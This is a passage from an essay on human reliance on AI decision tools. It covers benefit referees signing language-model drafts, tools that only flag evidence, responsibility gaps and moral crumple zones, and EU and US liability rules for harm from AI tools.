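American courts emphasize the explanation more than the thinking behind it. They require an agency to connect the facts it found with the choice it made, and a good draft may do that whether or not the official thought about the case. British and Australian courts can also strike down a decision if an official relied so heavily on technology that they failed to exercise their own discretion, but American law has no such doctrine. A Nevada referee who signs a well-written draft without much thought might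 therefore satisfy an American court but fail the Australian test.

### Could the machine's draft be better?

A referee with a long queue may write two hurried sentences, while a language model can answer every argument the claimant made, identify the relevant rule and do the same for the next claimant. Its decisions may also be more consistent, since Katz and Zamir found that language models varied less than people. Adam Samaha, a law professor whom Pasquale quotes, argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes be justified because it lets overworked officials make adequate decisions at a tolerable cost. Claimants who need the money for rent might prefer a quick ruling to a thoughtful one months later.

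Defenders of the practice can add that judges have long signed drafts by their clerks. Pasquale replies that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, while generative AI only predicts the next word. This reply is weak, because how a draft was produced does not settle whether its reasons are good. His argument from *Tickner* is better, but it applies to clerks as well as machines, because the minister in that case had relied on other people's work and the court held that he had failed to consider the representations.

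If the tool applies the wrong standard for what counts as a good reason for leaving a job, its drafts will be consistently wrong. A fuller explanation may also convince claimants that someone considered their arguments when nobody did.

The department could keep many of the benefits by changing the order of work. The referee would first record a decision and its main ground, for example that the claimant had good reason to resign because the employer had halved her hours. The tool would then write this up, answer the remaining arguments and list any evidence against the decision. This would take longer than five minutes, but much less than three hours if drafting takes up most of those three hours.

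Samaha considers whether "thoughtfulness audits" could detect rubber-stamping, but notes that rubber-stamping is hard to define, hard to verify and costly to look for. The department could avoid part of this difficulty by adding 50 invented cases to referees' queues, each with a draft that contradicts the evidence on an important fact, and counting how many of the mistakes they catch. Catching 45 would suggest that referees' signatures on real rulings reflect actual review, while it would be hard to call their review meaningful if they caught only five. The test would not show whether referees weigh difficult arguments properly, but someone who misses plain contradictions is probably not weighing arguments either.

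### When the referee doesn't know what the law requires

In *Hardwiring Hercules?* (*Arizona State Law Journal*), Cox (2026) discusses decision-makers who know the facts but are unsure what they ought to do. Cox calls this normative uncertainty and argues that it weakens the case for human judges as well as the case for machines.

Suppose a worker resigned to care for a sick parent, and the referee is 60 per cent confident that the law does not count this as a good reason. The referee thinks wrongly refusing benefits is five times as bad as wrongly paying them. If she refuses, the expected harm is 0.4 × 5, or 2. If she pays, it is 0.6 × 1, or 0.6. She therefore pays, and writes that caring for a parent is a good reason to resign, although she thinks this is probably not the law.

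The referee's stated reason differs from her real one, even though she is unbiased and knows exactly why she decided. Cox argues that judges who respond rationally to normative uncertainty will not generally give explanations that match their reasoning. If so, demanding such an explanation gives us no reason to prefer a human judge to a machine. But the referee could have written that the question was close and that she had resolved the doubt in the worker's favour. Cox's argument is a stronger objection to how judges usually write than to the idea that a person could explain a decision honestly.

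Supporters of automation often say that people have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox replies that this assumes the designers know what "better" means, or can simply choose a definition. A developer who programs in the more likely reading of the law would refuse every worker in this position and ignore how much worse a wrongful refusal is. Cox's title refers to Hercules, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, who always knows the right answer.

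A developer could instead program both readings into the tool, with the 60 per cent and the ratio of five to one, and the tool would recommend payment. But the developer would then have made the referee's judgement for her in every similar case. If the draft presents the law as settled, she will not know there was anything to decide. The tool would support her judgement better if it set out both readings and left the choice to her.

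### Giving the tool a different job

Buijsman proposes more generally that organisations can use opaque AI even in high-stakes decisions, but should avoid tools whose output is much the same as the final decision. If the tool produces something else, the person making the decision can explain it without explaining the tool.

One of his examples is a system for patients who may have sepsis. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it by referring to them.

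He also describes a Swedish study of breast-cancer screening, in which one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged possible cancer, the patient went for further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers. In a third example, a health insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the others to employees, who evaluate them without AI assistance and think of them as complicated cases. The employees pay many of these claims and can give their own reasons for rejecting the rest.

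The table applies the idea to the applicant from abroad with the blank credit history.

| | Tool recommends refusal | Tool flags missing documents |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer sees | "Refuse. Score 0.78, minimum 0.80." | "No credit history before arrival. Request foreign records." |
| What the officer does | Accepts or overrules the recommendation | Gets the records and applies the lender's written criteria |
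| What happens if the officer is careless | The applicant is refused because of a blank field | The file stays incomplete and the applicant can ask why |
| Reason the officer can give | "Our system scored you too low." | "Your records show ten years of repaid loans, so we approved you." |

In the first workflow, the officer would have to investigate the score to find the mistake, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that most officers would not. In the second, the officer looks at the evidence as part of the job.

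In the second workflow, the officer no longer sees the model's prediction and so may be worse at judging who will repay. The lender could give the officer an interpretable scorecard to use once the file is complete. The officer could then explain every point in the score, although somebody would still have to justify the threshold.

### When the flags shape the result

A tool can influence a decision without recommending one, because people base decisions on what they have looked at. Suppose 1,000 applicants have each left out a document that might help them. Half have domestic credit histories and half have foreign ones. The tool flags 90 per cent of the domestic files but only 40 per cent of the foreign ones. The officer requests the missing document for each flagged file and approves 70 per cent of those applicants. The officer decides the other files without the document and approves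 30 per cent.

| | Domestic history | Foreign history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Files the tool flags | 450 | 200 |
| Approved after a flag | 315 | 140 |
| Approved without a flag | 15 | 90 |
| Total approved | 330 (66%) | 230 (46%) |

The officers apply the same standards to everyone, and can truthfully tell a refused applicant that her file contained too little evidence of past repayment. But the whole difference of 100 approvals is due to the tool's choice of files. An applicant who asks why nobody requested her foreign records needs an explanation of the tool. Buijsman's proposal was supposed to make that explanation unnecessary.

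Flags that raise suspicion can affect who is punished, even when managers have a good reason for each punishment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report, mentions evidence of AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Suppose two offices each have 1,000 workers, one in ten of whom has broken a minor rule. If a tool flags 400 people at random in one office and 100 in the other, and managers investigate only those flagged, they will find about 40 offenders in the first office and 10 in the second. Workers in the first office are therefore about four times as likely to be punished.

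Buijsman's proposal therefore works best when the tool can only add to what people examine. The Swedish screening procedure comes close to this, because a radiologist examined every scan whatever the AI system found. But it removed the second radiologist, so the hospital still needed evidence that the new procedure missed no more cancers than the old one. A lender could get similar protection by requiring officers to check a fixed list of documents for every applicant and letting the tool only suggest extra ones. Officers could also fully check a random sample of unflagged files, which in the example above would soon reveal that the tool was overlooking foreign records.

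The sepsis system depends more on its users. If the system never suggests the right diagnosis, the doctor may never order the test that would reveal it. Buijsman acknowledges that he is assuming doctors will remain skilled at choosing tests themselves. A hospital could check this by occasionally asking doctors, before they see the system's suggestions, which tests they would order.

Nobody examines most of the claims that the insurer's tool pays. Buijsman considers this acceptable because people have no need to contest a payment. But someone whose claim an employee rejected might learn that the insurer had automatically paid an almost identical one. The employee can explain the rejection, but not why the other claim was paid without review. To explain that, the insurer would have to explain the score, or at least show from its regular checks how often the tool pays claims that an employee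 would have rejected.

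## Who is responsible when a machine-supported judgement is wrong?

Even a person who weighs the evidence properly will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an emergency doctor sees a man with chest pain. She is inclined to keep him overnight, but her reasons are not conclusive, and an opaque tool with a better record than hers rates his risk as low. She sends him home, where he has a heart attack. When his family asks who is responsible, they could mean who caused the harm, who is to blame, who has to answer for it or who has to pay for it.

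### Cause, blame, answering and paying

Several people helped to cause the harm. Staff could have treated the man at once if the doctor had kept him in hospital, and she would have kept him if the hospital had never bought the tool. This doesn't show that anyone did wrong, because careful decisions sometimes end badly. A person is to blame only if they acted wrongly and had no good excuse.

The doctor may have to answer for her decision even if she is not to blame. The hospital can ask her what she saw and why she deferred to the tool. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues compare many definitions of accountability and find this duty to give an account at the core of each.

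Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, distinguishes blame from a moral duty to compensate. Someone who borrows a neighbour's ladder and breaks it through bad luck may owe the neighbour a new one without deserving blame.

### The responsibility gap

Traditionally, people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives (Matthias, *The responsibility gap*, 2004). This rule works for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows that candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

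Matthias argues that learning machines do not fit the rule, because neither the maker nor the user can predict their behaviour. One example is a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. If the system diagnoses cancer in a healthy patient, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible, since the programmer did the best anyone could. There was also no expert available to check the result. He calls this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly be blamed.

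But the programmer did decide that a false alarm is better than a missed cancer, and can answer for that decision. So even when no one is to blame for an error, someone may still be able to answer for it. The argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. If a tool stops learning before a hospital buys it, the developer can at least test the version that doctors will use.

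*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into four gaps. The table gives a hospital example of each.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who is fairly to blame | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the tool's mistake |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient what her diagnosis rests on |
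| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their actions to a public forum | A public hospital cannot account for its waiting list because a supplier keeps the method secret |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager thinks only about the tool's technical benefits |

None of these gaps is entirely new, since large bureaucracies can also cause harm for which no individual is to blame. An explanation of the tool's output might help the doctor talk to her patient, but it would do nothing about the manager. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise people who expect a single technical or legal measure to close all four gaps.

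### Does the person deciding need the machine's reasons?

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explanations are often the best way to close the gap in blame. In their example, a hiring manager called Herbert rejects April, a Black applicant, on the recommendation of a biased system. An accreditation body has approved the system, so Herbert has good reason to think it is fair. Their argument has five steps:

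1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who is fairly to blame.
2. Developers and buyers often cannot be that person, so a human should make each decision after seeing the system's recommendation.
3. People are directly to blame for an action only if they are in a position to know what makes it wrong.
4. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but, without an explanation, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.
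5. To be to blame for discrimination, Herbert therefore needs access to the system's reasons.

Baum and colleagues give two arguments for the first step. The first is about incentives, since people who expect blame take more care. The second is about justice, since April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, was harmed by a system that people built and used. A large fine could also make the company careful, which weakens the incentive argument. The argument from justice is stronger, but April might get much of what she wants if the company admitted the wrong and apologised. Baum and colleagues accept that having someone answer for the decision would help, but they think April should also be able to blame someone.

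The second step relies on developers being unable to foresee each harmful output. But people can be to blame without foreseeing exactly what will happen. A drunk driver does not know whom he will hit. Similarly, a developer who knows that some records will have blank fields can expect mistakes without knowing which patients they will affect. Baum and colleagues also imagine a system that is the best anyone could build, so its developers have done nothing wrong. In that case, it seems odd to look for a guilty person among its users. If it was reasonable to build and sell the system, it may also have been reasonable for Herbert to follow it.

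The knowledge condition in the third step is widely accepted. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is not to blame for the death. It is less clear that Herbert needs an explanation to get the relevant knowledge. A table of rejection rates by race and sex might tell him more. If the explanation listed April's college, hobbies and postcode, Herbert would still have to notice that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. Baum and colleagues say only that explanations make this kind of discovery easier. That claim is reasonable, although in the used-car experiment people with explanations caught no more of the AI's errors than people without them.

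### When the doctor and the tool disagree

Baum and colleagues think a lack of explanation does the most damage when the system's ranking conflicts with the person's judgement. Herbert might want to shortlist April for good but inconclusive reasons. The system might rank her lower because it is biased, or because people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert cannot tell which, they say, his choice will be arbitrary. There is no point in having a system that is useful only when its ranking matches his judgement.

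The doctor's case suggests that this dilemma is less severe than it looks. Suppose half of the patients with this kind of chest pain need to stay in hospital. The tool judges 92 per cent of patients correctly and the doctor 85 per cent. These rates are the same for patients who need to stay and those who don't, and the tool's mistakes are independent of the doctor's.

| Per 1,000 patients | Tool right | Tool wrong |
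|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 782 | 68 |
| Doctor wrong | 138 | 12 |

The doctor and the tool agree about 794 patients and are right about 782 of them, or 98.5 per cent, so agreement gives the doctor good reason to be more confident. They disagree about the other 206 patients. The tool is right about 138 of these, or 67 per cent, so deferring to it would not be arbitrary.

Sending the man home could still be a mistake. In 103 cases, half of the disagreements, the doctor would keep the patient and the tool would recommend sending them home. If she follows the tool in these cases, about 34 people who need treatment will go home. If she follows her own view, about 69 people will spend an unnecessary night in hospital. She should keep all 103 if missing a patient who needs treatment is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary night, as it surely is when the danger is a heart attack. She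 can work this out without knowing the tool's reasons. She might therefore be to blame for sending the man home, even though the tool was more likely to be right than she was.

Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can settle some disagreements, but reply that the person and the system may have equally good records, and that a record can be hard to establish for some tasks. A company rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so their argument is stronger for Herbert than for the doctor. An explanation could also help the doctor pick out the 34 patients from the 103, which averages cannot do.

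### Is there really a gap?

Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are common or worrying. He imagines an engineer who releases an autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce the risks. She cannot predict what it will do, but if it injures someone, she is to blame for her carelessness. Anyone who is reckless or means to cause harm is also to blame. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone has taken proper care, and Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to describe when this happens.

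If Königs is right, responsibility gaps do not encourage carelessness, because careless people are still to blame. This is a good reply to the argument from incentives, but it does not address harms that arise from many small contributions, which he deliberately sets aside. For example, a supplier, a hospital and a doctor might each take what seems to be proper care but together create a dangerous arrangement.

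Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that it makes no sense to accept that responsibility gaps exist yet be indifferent to them, since a gap is by definition something missing. This objection is mostly about the word "gap", because Königs could say that some harms are nobody's fault and stop calling them gaps.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, but nobody can have a reason to do something impossible, so the two conditions cannot both hold. The argument depends on the principle that a reason to do something implies the ability to do it. That principle is open to doubt, since a bankrupt man arguably still has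 a reason to repay his friends.

Their account of why people believe in gaps is more convincing. Sometimes people overlook the possibility that nobody is to blame, as when a sober, careful driver has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. At other times they overlook someone who acted earlier. If a factory's safety officers fail to install a guard on a machine, they may be to blame for a later injury, although the workers running it are not.

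Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about control gaps, an idea they introduced in *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023). A control gap exists when a person or machine has less control than it should and so exposes others to unacceptable risk. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps. For the hospital, this means asking, before anyone is hurt, whether the tool is safe for patients with incomplete records.

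In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp later proposed keeping part of the old idea as an "epistemic" responsibility gap, where it is hard to find out who is to blame. This seems closest to what the man's family would face, because someone may well have been careless but the family might be unable to show who.

### Blaming the nearest person

When people cannot easily tell who was at fault for an error, they tend to blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

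Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error, although the plant's managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters, one of which had clogged on the night of the accident, and other people had designed the control room. The operators had information about the machine, but it misled them, as an unfaithful explanation could mislead a doctor.

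Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver was supposed to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Baum and colleagues see the driver as the most obvious candidate for blame and use the same accident to illustrate the advantage of having a person involved. Elish's account is a warning about their proposal, because an organisation that adds a person to have someone to blame may not give that person enough time, information or authority to prevent the harm.

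Other evidence suggests that people blame the operator even when they can see that automation made the error harder to avoid. TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*, describes an experiment about crashes in partly automated cars. Participants mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

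Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post hoc explanations could move blame even further from developers. People may blame a system that gives reasons because it looks like an agent acting on them. Explanations may also make the people affected by a decision seem to have more control over it than they do. If a lender tells the applicant from abroad that 2,000 less debt would have secured the loan, the refusal starts to look like the applicant's fault, even though the lender misread a blank field. Developers could exploit both effects to avoid blame.

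The evidence Lima and colleagues cite does not test this directly. It shows that people blame algorithms for harm, and that they blame an AI system that makes bail decisions about as much as they blame a human judge. But the studies did not compare systems that explain themselves with systems that don't. Some of the same researchers made that comparison in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 people. Explainability did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. The claim about people on the receiving end of decisions remains plausible but unproven.

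### The man with chest pain

Suppose the man once had treatment for heart disease in another country and did not think to mention it. His hospital record is blank under "previous heart disease", and the tool counts a blank as "none". With the correct entry, the tool would have recommended keeping him. In one version of the case, the doctor sees only "low risk". In the other, she also sees "previous heart disease: blank, counted as none".

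| | How they contributed | To blame if the tool gave no explanation? | To blame if it gave one? | What they must answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Sent him home | Yes, if the risk of a missed heart attack should have outweighed the tool's better record | More clearly, if she had time to ask about his heart and did not | Her examination, and why she changed her mind |
| Hospital | Bought the tool and told staff to use it | Yes, if it never tested the tool on incomplete records | Yes, and also if doctors had no time to read the explanation | Its choice of tool, its tests and its staffing |
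| Developer | Made the tool count blanks as "none" | Yes, if it should have expected blanks and did not warn the hospital | Perhaps less, because it disclosed the assumption, but a warning does not excuse an avoidable fault | Its design, tests and warnings |
| Regulator | Allowed the tool onto the market | Only if it overlooked evidence it should have examined | The same | Its standards for approval |

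The explanation makes the biggest difference to the doctor, because it gives her a chance to save the patient and a larger share of the blame if she does not take it. This is fair if she had a few minutes to ask the patient a question. If she had thirty patients waiting and the explanation appeared on the fourth screen, the developer and the hospital have used it to shift blame from themselves to her.

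The doctor could also harm a patient by overriding the tool. Suppose it correctly rates a second patient as high risk, but she thinks he has indigestion and sends him home. The tool's output did not cause the harm, so the developer and regulator bear little responsibility, unless doctors had learned to ignore the tool because of frequent false alarms. Even without an explanation, the doctor knows that the tool is right in about two-thirds of their disagreements and that a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, so she would need strong evidence to justify sending him home.

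An AI tool's explanation could make a clinician more or less to blame for a wrong decision. If it points to an abnormal heart tracing that she never looked at, she has no excuse. If it gives the patient's postcode as the main reason, she might sensibly conclude that the tool has made a mistake. But a tool can be right for reasons that sound silly, so the explanation might lead her to the wrong decision and also excuse her for making it.

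Compensation follows different rules. The first man's family could sue the doctor or the hospital for negligence, but they would normally have to prove that the care fell below a reasonable standard. They could also sue the developer if the tool was defective. They are unlikely to get money from the regulator, because in many countries it is hard to sue regulators over their approvals.

### Compensation without an explanation

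Under pure strict liability, the developer would pay whenever its tool caused harm, and nobody would need to explain why the tool had rated the man as low risk. Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault.

Strict liability can also make products safer. If the blank-field fault harms ten patients a year and the developer pays 200,000 for each, the developer could profitably spend up to 2 million a year on preventing the harm. Its engineers will then want an explanation of the fault, even though the law does not require one.

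The EU's new Product Liability Directive moves some way in this direction. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not fault. If they present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity. The company still has some defences. For example, unless national law excludes this defence, it can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

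The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, so the man's family could use it. April and the refused loan applicant could not, because neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough for a claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. People with complaints like April's or the loan applicant's therefore have to rely mainly on discrimination law, data protection law and national rules on negligence.

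In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over defects in the Character.AI chatbot app's design to proceed against its maker, but that ruling does not bind other courts. In many states, someone who sues over a product's design must also show that a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. So even under strict liability, the family might need an expert to explain how the tool treated blanks and how it could have treated them differently.

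Even if the family receives generous compensation, they may never learn why the man died or hear anyone admit a mistake. Other hospitals may not hear about the fault if the developer settles the claim quietly. The developer may also leave the fault in place if repairing it costs more than the damages. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the expectation that new liability rules will be enough without changes in people's moral and social practices.

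### Owing an explanation without having the evidence

The hospital may want to explain what happened but be unable to. In November 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot. They argue that EU law is getting better at identifying who must explain a decision, but that the organisation with this duty often lacks the evidence to do so.

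A single output can depend on a hospital's records, a software supplier's settings, a model from another company and the cloud service that runs it. According to Jankov and Piernot, organisations often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the version of the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieved or the threshold. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that a hospital tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. The hospital could then show that the system received the man's file and returned "low risk", but rerunning the file might produce a different answer.

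Long chains of suppliers make this more likely. If an explanation needs records from four organisations, and each independently keeps its part for 90 per cent of decisions, all four parts will exist for only about 66 per cent of decisions ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). The hospital could improve its chances by insisting, before it signs each contract, that the supplier record the version and settings behind every output and keep those records for as long as patients can sue.

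*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses whether people can make themselves responsible for harm caused by AI simply by saying that they are. A hospital's medical director could promise in advance to answer for the tool's mistakes and to see that patients receive compensation. But the director would also need the power to demand suppliers' records and switch the tool off. Without that power, the hospital would only have shifted the blame from emergency department staff to a director who also had little control over the tool.
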